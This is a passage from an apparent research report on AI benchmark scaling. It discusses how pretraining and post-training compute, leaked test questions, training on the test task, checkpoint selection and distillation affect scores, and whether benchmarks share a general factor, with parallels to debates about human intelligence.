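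They concluded that model size still limits knowledge, while small models can now come close to the top in maths. Hardy and colleagues' finding that bigger models have an extra advantage on MMLU-Pro is consistent with this. So is a result from an older version of the leaderboard, where MMLU was the only one of six benchmarks on which more pretraining compute still clearly raised the boundary in a later period.

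But we can't attribute all of the rise in maths to post-training, because the comparison holds model size constant while pretraining compute grows. By a standard approximation, pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token. A 13-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1.6 × 10²³ operations for 2 trillion tokens, and ten times as many for 20 trillion. Newer small models may also have seen more maths during pretraining. When Zhang and colleagues plotted MATH Level 5 scores against compute instead of size, the newer models raised the boundary mainly at the high-compute end. If better post-training alone were responsible, models with little pretraining should have improved too.

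The last row of the table also fits poorly with the two-axis hypothesis, because size has a larger effect on maths than on knowledge. The effect is hard to see in percentages because attainable scores on MATH Level 5 are already close to 100%. If the logarithm of size is natural, doubling a model's size from 13 billion parameters would raise the attainable score from 94% to about 96% on MATH Level 5, and from 52% to about 60% on MMLU-Pro. Larger models might still score much higher than smaller ones on a harder maths test.

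Evidence from leading commercial models fits the hypothesis better. Among those with known pretraining compute, GPQA Diamond scores rose clearly with compute, but MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME scores did not. However, there are few such models, and their post-training differs greatly.

### One component that rises with compute

When Zhang and colleagues ran a PCA on the leaderboard scores, three components explained about 95% of the variance. Only the first component's boundary clearly rose with pretraining compute, and the other two were almost flat. This agrees with Ruan and colleagues' finding that the first component closely followed the logarithm of compute within model families.

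The flat lines suggest that more pretraining moves a model up the general factor while other choices determine its particular strengths, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The sign of a component is arbitrary, and the fitted curve can't fall, so a component that declined with compute would also look flat. Even if the smaller components don't depend on pretraining compute, they needn't follow post-training compute, since they could reflect the choice of training data or the format of the test.

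### How scores grow with reinforcement learning

Researchers have measured the effect of post-training compute more directly by running reinforcement learning for a long time and testing the model along the way. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on such experiments. They described the results with this curve:

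$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, $A$ is the ceiling that share approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the share rises. Suppose a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 61%, and makes half of that gain after 2,000 GPU-hours, with $B = 1$.

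| GPU-hours of reinforcement learning | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 45.5% |
| 8,000 | 54.8% |
| 32,000 | 59.2% |

The first quadrupling of compute adds about nine points, and the second adds about four.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the second half. But the curve's ceiling depended on technical details as well as compute. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Two developers who use the same amount of compute for post-training can therefore get quite different results.

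Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to held-out problems from the same collection they used for training, which makes prediction easier. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also forecast scores on other tasks. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training and extended them to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts for maths were accurate, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. With maths training alone, scores kept rising by about the same amount for each doubling of compute. When Cheng and colleagues added code problems, scores began to level off.

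The effects on other skills also depended on the base model. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same maths problems, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside maths. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports steady gains on maths tests across Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but only marginal gains in code and science. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles. More post-training compute therefore doesn't improve all reasoning skills together, so a forecaster also needs to know what kind of problems the developer trained the model on.

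Skills can improve together when developers train on several of them. In Khatri and colleagues' joint run on maths and code, the two curves rose in parallel, which would help preserve the correlation between maths and coding benchmarks. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) instead describes training three specialists, one for science and maths, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combining them into one model. Its scores on AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified rose over thousands of steps, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute.

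### Longer reasoning at test time

A model can also use more compute when it answers. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this, unlike training, adds to the cost of every question. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) treats it as a third way to improve a model, alongside pretraining and reinforcement learning.

In practice, the effect of longer reasoning is hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues found that letting a model write up to 32,000 tokens during training, instead of 14,000, slowed its early progress but raised the highest performance it could reach. When Meta penalised its model for thinking too long, the model first improved on tests such as AIME by reasoning at greater length, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again as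 it improved further. The length of a model's reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning it has had.

Scores also depend on how long evaluators let a model reason. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored much higher on OTIS Mock AIME when it could reason for longer, without any further training. A forecaster who compares two models at different settings could mistake the effect of reasoning length for a difference in training.

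### Factual recall and model size

The evidence that knowledge follows pretraining is strongest for simple facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list academic references on 24 topics, then checked whether the references existed and were relevant. Among 16 models with known sizes from 1 to 405 billion parameters, the logarithm of size explained 79% of the variation in average quality. Adding the number of published works on each topic gave this formula for quality on a scale from 0 to 1:

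$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19)$$

$P$ is the number of parameters in billions, and $S$ is the number of works on the topic. The formula gives these values for the most and least common topics in the study:

| Parameters | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | Preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
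| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Even very large models have trouble with rare facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found a similar rise with simpler facts, such as capital cities and the sports that athletes play. The accuracy of Qwen3 base models increased from 28% at 0.6 billion parameters to 64% at 14 billion. Post-training had no consistent effect on how much models relied on memorised facts when the prompt contradicted them.

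These studies measure model size, which isn't the same as pretraining compute. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) found that, for a fixed amount of pretraining compute, a larger model helps more with knowledge questions and more training text helps more with code. Two developers with the same pretraining compute can therefore produce models with different strengths before any post-training.

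Post-training also affects how much of its knowledge a model can use. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model never stored from facts it stored but can't recall. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered directly, but only 11% to 12% when they could think first. This fits DeepSeek-R1's gain in factual recall during reinforcement learning. Pretraining seems to determine which facts a model stores, while reasoning helps it recall them.

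### Stronger base models gain more from post-training

The most serious problem for the two-axis hypothesis is that the effects of pretraining and post-training don't simply add up. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could control both stages. They pretrained small models on human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. After 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they arrived at this formula for the share of puzzles solved:

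$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

$L$ measures how badly the pretrained model predicts moves in games it hasn't seen, $N$ is its number of parameters, $T$ is the amount of pretraining data, $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement learning compute, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. The slope $g$ grew with the amount of pretraining data (its correlation with $\log T$ was 0.84). It would have been the same for every model if pretraining and reinforcement learning had separate effects.

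Suppose a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 5 points to a model with little pretraining and 10 points to a model with much more. After two such increases, the gap between them has widened by 10 points, although both had the same post-training. An analyst who saw only the finished models might attribute the whole gap to either pretraining or post-training, depending on which one they had data for.

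Shen and colleagues' largest chess model had only 1 billion parameters, and chess is much narrower than the reasoning people want from a language model. They found the same pattern when they trained one language model of that size on maths. Experiments with larger models also agree:

- Khatri and colleagues' larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and it had a higher ceiling.
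- Tan and colleagues found that larger models learned more from the same compute, although the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model was even ahead of the 72-billion one because it could take more training steps for the same compute.
- On MuSR, Zhang and colleagues found no clear benefit from size among pretrained models, but a much clearer one after post-training.

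This interaction could help to preserve the general factor. Stronger pretraining raises knowledge directly, and it also raises reasoning by making post-training more effective.

### Missing compute figures

A direct test of the two-axis hypothesis would compare many models' benchmark scores with their pretraining and post-training compute, but developers rarely publish post-training compute. Khatri and colleagues cite one of the few exceptions, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, but that isn't enough to work out how much either model used.

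Meta reports smooth gains from reinforcement learning but measures the training in steps, which vary widely in size. One step in Cheng and colleagues' experiments used 8,192 answers, while a standard step in Khatri and colleagues' maths experiments used 768. One answer can also be many times longer than another.

The boundary between pretraining and post-training is also unclear. After pretraining on 30 trillion tokens, Microsoft AI trained its base model on another 3.55 trillion, with more emphasis on science, maths and code, to prepare it for reinforcement learning. An analyst would probably count this extra training as pretraining compute, although its purpose was to improve reasoning.

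When post-training compute is unknown, researchers often use a model's release date as a substitute, although newer models also differ from older ones in other ways. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling both kinds of compute in a grid of 36 combinations. Testing a similar grid of language models on both knowledge and reasoning would show whether the two abilities respond differently to pretraining and post-training compute.

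## When do benchmark-targeted training and distillation raise scores without broad capability?

Scores rise without broad capability when training teaches a model something that helps on one test, or one type of test, but on little else. This can happen in four ways, each with different effects on related scores and on the correlations between benchmarks.

| | Score on the benchmark itself | Scores on related benchmarks | Correlations across models |
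|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions leak into the training data | Rises through memorisation | Hardly change | Fall for that benchmark if only some models saw the questions |
| The developer trains on the kind of task in the test | Rises | Rise on tests with the same format or skill | Rise among tests of that kind and fall between them and other tests |
| The developer releases whichever version scored best | Rises, partly by luck | Rise by less | Change little |
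| The model learns from a stronger one (distillation) | Rises | Rise where they need a skill that the teacher demonstrated | Depend on which of the teacher's skills the students learn |

### Leaked test questions

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* measured how training on test data raises scores in a controlled experiment. The study pretrained models with up to 344 million parameters on web text that contained different numbers of copies of the MATH test set. More copies led to higher scores, but the gains came from superficial memorisation. Longer solutions were exponentially harder to memorise, so leaks probably matter most on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. Further training on fresh text reduced the effect of the leaked copies.

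Like any other shift in scores, a leak weakens a benchmark's correlations only if some models gain more from it than others.

The most direct check is to test models on new questions. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some model families, including Mistral and Phi, did noticeably worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Even the models that did worse still solved many of the new problems.

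Developers can also search their training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for identical passages, near-duplicates and items with the same meaning. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers had published no overlap statistics for most models.

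Outsiders can still look for signs of a leak in the scores. In *Prescriptive Scaling*, which also estimated what scores a pretraining budget can reach, Zhang and colleagues compared results on AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Only models released after 6 February 2025 could have trained on the AIME 2025 questions, while MATH-500 was older than every model in the sample. If the later models had memorised AIME answers, they should have scored higher on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predicted. The test used this regression:

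$$\text{logit}(y_i) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(m_i) + \gamma\,\text{post}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ and $m_i$ are model $i$'s scores on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, as proportions, and $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ undoes the S-shaped curve. The variable $\text{post}_i$ is 1 for models released after the AIME questions and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ measures the excess in the later models' AIME performance that their MATH-500 scores don't explain. Among 90 models, this excess was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

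This is evidence against a large, widespread leak, but a modest one remains possible. If the p-value is two-sided, a 95% confidence interval would run from slightly below zero to about 2.4 times the estimated excess. The regression also can't detect the effect of general training on competition maths, which would raise both scores. Even a statistically significant excess could have had a cause other than a leak, such as newer models having improved most on harder problems.

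### Giving every model the same preparation

Training a model on tasks similar to those in a test can raise its score even if it never sees the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and don't consider it cheating. For example, a developer might add multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data because users will ask the model questions. But models are hard to compare if some have had much more of this training than others.

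They compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, using this equation for a model's accuracy $A$:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

$C$ is pretraining compute, $c_e$ is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers began to mention such practices in their reports, and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is therefore the newer models' advantage at the same compute, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

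Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same fine-tuning and tested it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths problems. Afterwards, the newer models' advantage was small and no longer statistically significant on either test. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, and some rose from chance to well above it.

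The researchers also reproduced the advantage by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models. Those copies outscored the rest by slightly more than the newer models had. Fine-tuning both groups then removed the gap.

Another experiment changed the test format. ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, in which the software checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in that format, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the options and had the models choose one, as MMLU does. Changing MMLU to the cloze format removed their advantage there. Newer models had therefore become better at multiple-choice questions without necessarily gaining knowledge. Memorised MMLU answers can't explain their improvement on the reformatted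 ARC questions.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because there was no similar change of format. Training on 600,000 maths problems could teach an older model some real maths. If older and newer models score equally after that training, it may mean only that the newer models had learned the maths earlier.

Giving the models equal preparation also changed their rankings. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, and one moved by 21. The newer models' gain in the best score for a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

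In a forecasting model, this kind of training raises the intercepts of a whole group of tests. In Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws, a better training recipe only makes a model family turn compute into capability more efficiently. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that training on the test task may be the main way developers gain this efficiency. If so, a forecast that treats a higher MMLU score as greater general capability will be too high for tests in other formats.

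A search for copied benchmark questions probably won't reveal that pretraining data was chosen to match the benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to choose pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, and even the highest-ranked documents were only moderately similar to those examples.

### Uneven preparation and the general factor

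If models differ in how much they were trained for each test, the general factor should be weaker. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this on 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using that benchmark's training questions.

| | Models as released | After equal preparation |
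|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings (Kendall's τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| First component's share of variance | 70% | 86% |
| Second component's share | 13% | 7% |
| First component's share, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

A τ of 0.52 means two benchmarks rank a random pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time (ignoring ties), and a τ of 0.76 means they do so about 88% of the time. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, so some of what looked like separate abilities was probably uneven preparation for the benchmarks.

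Another result suggests that fine-tuning did not create this agreement by making the models more alike. The researchers measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025, which none could have seen in training. Among base models, the rankings on this measure before fine-tuning agreed closely with the benchmark rankings afterwards (τ = 0.78).

The sample limits what this result shows about current models. The models ranged from 70 million to about 14 billion parameters, so size may account for most of the differences that remained after fine-tuning. None of them were reasoning models. The result also applies to models fine-tuned for a particular task, while most people use models as released.

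### Choosing the version that scored best

Developers usually train several versions of a model and have to pick one. If they pick by benchmark score, the winner's score will be partly luck. Suppose 20 versions would all get 60% on an unlimited supply of questions. On a benchmark with 500 questions, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the best version will score about 64% on average. On a test with only 30 questions, like AIME, it will score about 77%. (Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, which makes the real effect smaller. Averaging over several attempts at each question also helps.)

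Some of the gain is real if the versions differ in quality. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, the top-scoring version on the 500-question test will score about 5.5 points above the average version, and about 2.5 of those points will be real. Only the real part can carry over to other benchmarks. The developer can avoid this inflation by using half of the questions to choose a version and reporting its score on the other half.

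Selection of this kind doesn't affect correlations much, unless one developer selects for maths and another for code. Choosing training data by benchmark score can have larger effects, because it changes what the model learns. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining data mixtures after extensive benchmark testing. That amounts to training on the test task indirectly, even if the developers added no test questions to the data.

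### Distillation from a stronger model

Early attempts at distillation often copied style better than ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first found the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but the models had barely improved on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover well. They had copied ChatGPT's confident tone without becoming much more accurate.

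Distillation from reasoning models has worked better, perhaps because the student model is trained on full solutions and not just final answers. It can also take very little data. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) cites s1-32B, which was trained on only 1,000 questions with written reasoning and beat o1-preview on competition maths by up to 27%. A thousand examples can't cover much maths, so the training probably drew mostly on abilities the model already had.

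Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, checked whether such gains survive equal preparation. They prepared each model in two steps:

1. Train it by reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, so that it learns the format.
2. Train it on the test questions without their answers, rewarding it when it agrees with the majority of its own attempts.

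Before practice at the test's format, versions of Qwen2.5-Math with extra reasoning training outscored their base model by an average of 27%, but afterwards this advantage almost vanished. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, stayed consistently ahead. This suggests that distillation from a strong teacher can add ability that practice at the test's format doesn't.

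The models trained on test questions without seeing the answers, and they did almost as well on questions that Wang and Heckel had held back. This makes leakage less of a concern than the second step itself, which is reinforcement learning on maths. That step may have given the base models some of the reasoning training that the other versions had already received, so the advantage that disappeared could have been partly real.

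Unfamiliarity can also make models score below their ability. On a clinical diagnosis benchmark, base models scored poorly at first but reached accuracy comparable to doctors' after the same two steps.

### How distillation changes a model's profile

Recent studies show that distillation on maths often helps with science but does little for instruction following. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student that learned only maths, from a smaller specialist, by two methods:

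| | GPQA Diamond | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 38.9 | 26.3 |
| Smaller maths specialist | 51.8 | 26.0 |
| Student after ordinary distillation | 54.4 | 25.9 |
| Student after the new method | 56.5 | 27.0 |

The student gained more than 15 points on a graduate-level science test and outscored the specialist. Its scores on IFBench, which tests following precise instructions, changed by less than one point. Both tests loaded highly on the general factor in Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis, so a rise in that factor should have lifted both. The improvement extended beyond maths but fell short of a gain in general capability, like the improvement from reinforcement learning on maths in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

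Other evidence also points to some transfer. In *SimOPD* (2026), maths distillation improved scores on ARC Challenge, GPQA and a multidisciplinary test. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), it improved scores on science benchmarks. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), four student models trained on maths all improved their average over MMLU, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of physical common sense. A higher average doesn't rule out a lower score on one of the tests, though.

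Distillation transfers factual knowledge less well. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025) reports that a student with 1.5 billion parameters overtook its teacher on grade-school maths but improved little on MMLU-Pro. The paper attributes the small improvement to the many different facts a model must memorise for general knowledge tests. This agrees with the evidence that factual recall depends heavily on model size.

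Distillation can therefore strengthen or weaken the general factor. If students learn all of a strong teacher's skills, their scores on different tests will rise together. If developers distil only maths, a small model can match a much larger one on maths tests but not on knowledge tests, and the correlation between the two kinds of test will fall. Students of the same teacher may also share its strengths and weaknesses, in which case counting them as independent models exaggerates the evidence, as it does for fine-tunes of one base model.

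### A measure taken from the model's weights

Some researchers look for measures of capability that don't depend on test answers. *DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorted each model's weights into groups that push its output towards similar words, then measured how much the weights within each group differed. Across 48 models, the ranking on this measure correlated at 0.90 with the ranking by average score on five benchmarks.

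Cui and colleagues then fine-tuned six of the models on the test sets, using a fresh copy of the model for each benchmark and training it on all the test questions and answers. They compared each copy's new rank with the other models' original ranks. The copies rose in the benchmark rankings, except where a model was already first, while their ranks on the internal measure stayed largely unchanged, with a move of one place or less counted as stable.

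This measure is a promising way to detect inflated scores, but it isn't yet a test of real capability. Fine-tuning often changes a model's weights only slightly, so the measure might also not change after training that makes the model better at many things. The experiment didn't include such training. The measure's correlation with benchmark scores may also have a simpler explanation. Grouping the weights without tracing their effect on words gave a correlation of 0.80, and the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

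### Telling targeted gains from broad ones

The best way to identify a targeted gain is to change one feature of the test at a time. Suppose a new model scores 15 points higher than its predecessor on a multiple-choice medical exam. An evaluator could make four comparisons:

1. **New questions in the same style.** If the gain disappears, the model had probably memorised answers or the developer had picked a lucky version.
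2. **The same questions in another format.** If the gain disappears when the model has to write its own answers, it had become better at multiple choice.
3. **Equal practice for both models.** If the older model catches up after a little practice, the difference was mostly familiarity. If it needs extensive medical training to catch up, the newer model had probably learned some medicine.
4. **Tests of other skills.** If coding, long conversations and planning also improve, roughly in proportion to their loadings, the gain is broad.

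A gain can pass the first three checks and fail the last one. In that case the model has become better at medicine, which is useful to a hospital, but its exam score is a poor predictor of how well it writes code.

Training on many tasks at once can produce broad improvement even if each task helps only slightly with the others. Suppose practice on one type of task raises scores on it by 10 points and on every other type by 1 point. Training on a single type produces a very uneven model. If the small gains add up, training on 20 types raises scores on each of them by 29 points and on untrained types by 20. Real gains would probably overlap and total less, and some training lowers scores on other tasks, as when RLHF reduced InstructGPT's reading comprehension scores.

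Distillation during pretraining gives some support to this idea, because the student learns from a teacher on all kinds of text. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that distillation improved predictions by up to 8.9% on unfamiliar text and up to 4.3% on text like the training data. With one small teacher, the student got slightly worse at predicting text like its training data but better at predicting unfamiliar text and answering benchmark questions.

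A developer who trains a model on hundreds of tasks may have covered most of the benchmarks that an evaluator would use for the fourth comparison. The evaluator then needs types of task that the developer left out of training, because new questions of a familiar type would only test whether the model had memorised the old ones.

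## Is the general factor a property of the models or of what developers choose to train?

The general factor probably reflects both the models themselves and what developers choose to train. Pretraining seems to improve many abilities together, while much of what developers add afterwards improves only the skills they target. Benchmark scores alone can't show how much each contributes, because several different causes produce the same correlations.

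Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. They do that work because customers want models that can do many things.

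AI history has examples that fit both hypotheses. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict web text, yet they did well on many language tasks that had previously needed specialised systems. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still treats the question as open.

### How growing budgets can produce a general factor

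Suppose that ten skills have nothing to do with one another, so money spent on one does nothing for the rest. Each doubling of the spending on a skill adds the same amount to its benchmark score. Measured in doublings, model $i$'s score on skill $k$ is

$$x_{ik} = \log_2 B_i + \log_2 w_{ik}$$

where $B_i$ is the model's training budget and $w_{ik}$ is the share that goes to skill $k$. The shares vary independently, with a standard deviation of one doubling. (Budgets also cover other things, so the ten shares needn't add up to a fixed total.) All developers have the same budget at any given time, and it doubles every six months.

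Two benchmarks then share only the budget, so their correlation is $V/(V+1)$, where $V$ is the variance of $\log_2 B$. If developers release models at a steady rate over a period in which the budget doubles $D$ times, $V = D^2/12$.

| Period covered by the sample | Correlation between any two benchmarks | First component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.08 | 17% |
| 1 year | 0.25 | 33% |
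| 2 years | 0.57 | 61% |
| 3.5 years | 0.80 | 82% |

Over three and a half years, the general factor in this example is about as strong as the ones researchers find in real benchmark data, even though no skill helps any other. Haznitrama and colleagues took the high loadings in their analysis as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The loadings here are just as high, even though the ten benchmarks measure ten different things.

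This simple version is incomplete, because it implies that the correlations would vanish once an analyst subtracted the time trend. In Krakauer's data, the average correlation was still 0.71 after that step. Budget differences among models released at the same time could explain this. If budgets at a given date had a standard deviation of about 1.6 doublings, the example would produce a correlation of 0.71 with no time trend. A model one standard deviation above average would then have about three times the typical budget for its date, which is a modest difference when developers sell small, cheap models alongside their largest ones.

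### The same dispute about human intelligence

Psychologists have argued about a similar question about human intelligence for more than a century. Spearman attributed the correlations among mental tests to a single cause, which he thought of as mental energy. A general factor doesn't by itself support his view. Kovacs and Conway (2016) point out in *Process Overlap Theory* that a set of tests that all correlate positively must have a general factor as a matter of algebra. A theory still has to explain why the correlations are positive.

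Godfrey Thomson showed that many small causes could do the job. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to represent the elements of the mind. A "test" was a set of dice, a boy's score was their total, and two tests correlated if they shared dice:

$$r = \frac{\text{dice in common}}{\sqrt{\text{dice in test 1} \times \text{dice in test 2}}}$$

For example, two tests that use 20 and 21 dice and share five of them have a correlation of 0.24. Thomson arranged 145 dice into ten tests so that no die counted in more than five tests. He and some students then threw all the dice 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys.

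Spearman tested for a general factor by checking whether the columns of the correlation table were proportional to one another, which would give a value of 1. Thomson's dice gave 1.04, and he calculated that a researcher would need more than a thousand boys to distinguish his arrangement from one with a true general factor. Thomson chose his arrangement by hand, but later simulations don't depend on a hand-picked arrangement. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) randomly assigned 2,766 independent abilities to 11 tests, and one factor accounted for 48% of the variance. The average over a thousand repeats was 29%.

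Thomson added that general ability might still exist. *Measuring mental capacity* fits a modern version of his model to test scores and calls it "statistically indistinguishable" from Spearman's model.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, replies that Thomson only cut general ability into pieces. In Thomson's later version, each test draws at random on a share $p$ of a common pool of elements. The expected correlation between two tests is $\sqrt{p_1 p_2}$, which is what a general factor with loadings of $\sqrt{p_1}$ and $\sqrt{p_2}$ would give. Tredoux's point has some force for AI, where correlations are unusually high. To produce the mean correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found, each benchmark would have to use about 73% of the pool, and elements used that widely are nearly general. But the distinction still matters in practice, because training could improve some elements and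 not others.

Abilities could also correlate because they help one another grow. A better short-term memory, for instance, helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, call this mutualism. They simulated 1,000 people with 16 mental processes, each with its own independent limit $K_i$. Every process gave every other a small boost, so each one eventually settled at

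$$x_i = K_i + 0.05\sum_{j \neq i} x_j$$

The processes had limits averaging 3 but reached about 12, so three-quarters of the average person's ability came from the processes strengthening one another. The correlations were around 0.5, and a single factor fit the data well.

Kovacs and Conway's own theory, process overlap, is closer to Thomson's. They propose that tests require both specialised processes and general "executive" ones, such as those involved in working memory. Scores correlate because many different tests require the executive processes. Epoch AI mentions a possible equivalent in AI: gains on the ECI may come largely from models staying coherent over longer stretches of reasoning. This coherence would help with both long proofs and long coding tasks without being a general intelligence.

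Evidence from brain injuries has been used against more than one of these theories. Damage to one area can harm verbal ability and spare spatial ability, or the reverse. Kovacs and Conway treat this as evidence against the idea that people use one general ability on every test. Van der Maas and colleagues report that Spearman's defenders used similar cases against Thomson, whose theory seems to imply that damage would harm many abilities at once.

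### What each account predicts when training changes

These accounts fit the same scores but predict different results when someone intervenes. Suppose two tests correlate at about 0.5, and training raises the score on one by one standard deviation. The table shows the expected gain on the other test, which nobody trained for.

| Why the tests correlate | What the training does | Gain on the untrained test (standard deviations) |
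|---|---|---|
| One ability, equal loadings | Raises that ability | 1.0 |
| Shared elements (Thomson) | Improves all the elements of the trained test equally | 0.5 |
| Mutualism, with the settings above | Raises the limit on one process | 0.17 |
| Budgets that grow together | Pays for one skill | 0 |

Process overlap has no row because the gain depends on whether the training improves the executive processes or only the specialised ones.

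The effect of a new training recipe on the factor structure would also depend on whether models have one underlying ability or many. With one ability, the recipe raises models' scores on the factor and improves each benchmark in proportion to its loading, so old forecasts keep working. If there are many abilities, the loadings depend on how developers divide their money. In the budget example, suppose developers start to specialise and the standard deviation of the budget shares doubles. In the sample covering 3.5 years, the correlations fall from 0.80 to 0.51 and the first component's share of the variance falls from 82% to 55%, even though models learn in the same way as before.

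A skill that nobody trains should improve along with everything else if the one-ability hypothesis is true, but stay the same if the many-abilities hypothesis is true. Burnham concludes from this that in a many-abilities world, models can still improve at nearly everything, but only while developers can afford each improvement.

### Which hypothesis fits the evidence better?

Burnham's evidence that models have many abilities rather than one is the second component in Epoch AI's data, which mostly separates Claude models from OpenAI's. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths as a side effect. A single ability can't explain that, but one large ability plus a few specialities can. Burnham doesn't consider the evidence very strong.

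Developers also spend heavily on specialised data, such as reinforcement learning environments for particular industries. They would have less reason to do so if improvements in one area always carried over to all the others. But as Burnham says, they could be buying these environments and still getting excellent transfer to other tasks. The spending shows that developers expect the data to be useful, but not how much it improves performance on other tasks.

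Transfer experiments are more informative. Reinforcement learning on maths improved science scores a lot but instruction following hardly at all, which rules out both extremes. Haznitrama and colleagues' loadings imply a correlation of about 0.75 between maths and instruction following among finished models. If shared elements alone produced that correlation, instruction following should have gained about three-quarters as much as maths, in standard deviations. By this rough comparison, much of the correlation probably comes from something else, such as developers training for both skills.

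Tasks that developers probably never trained on give mixed results:

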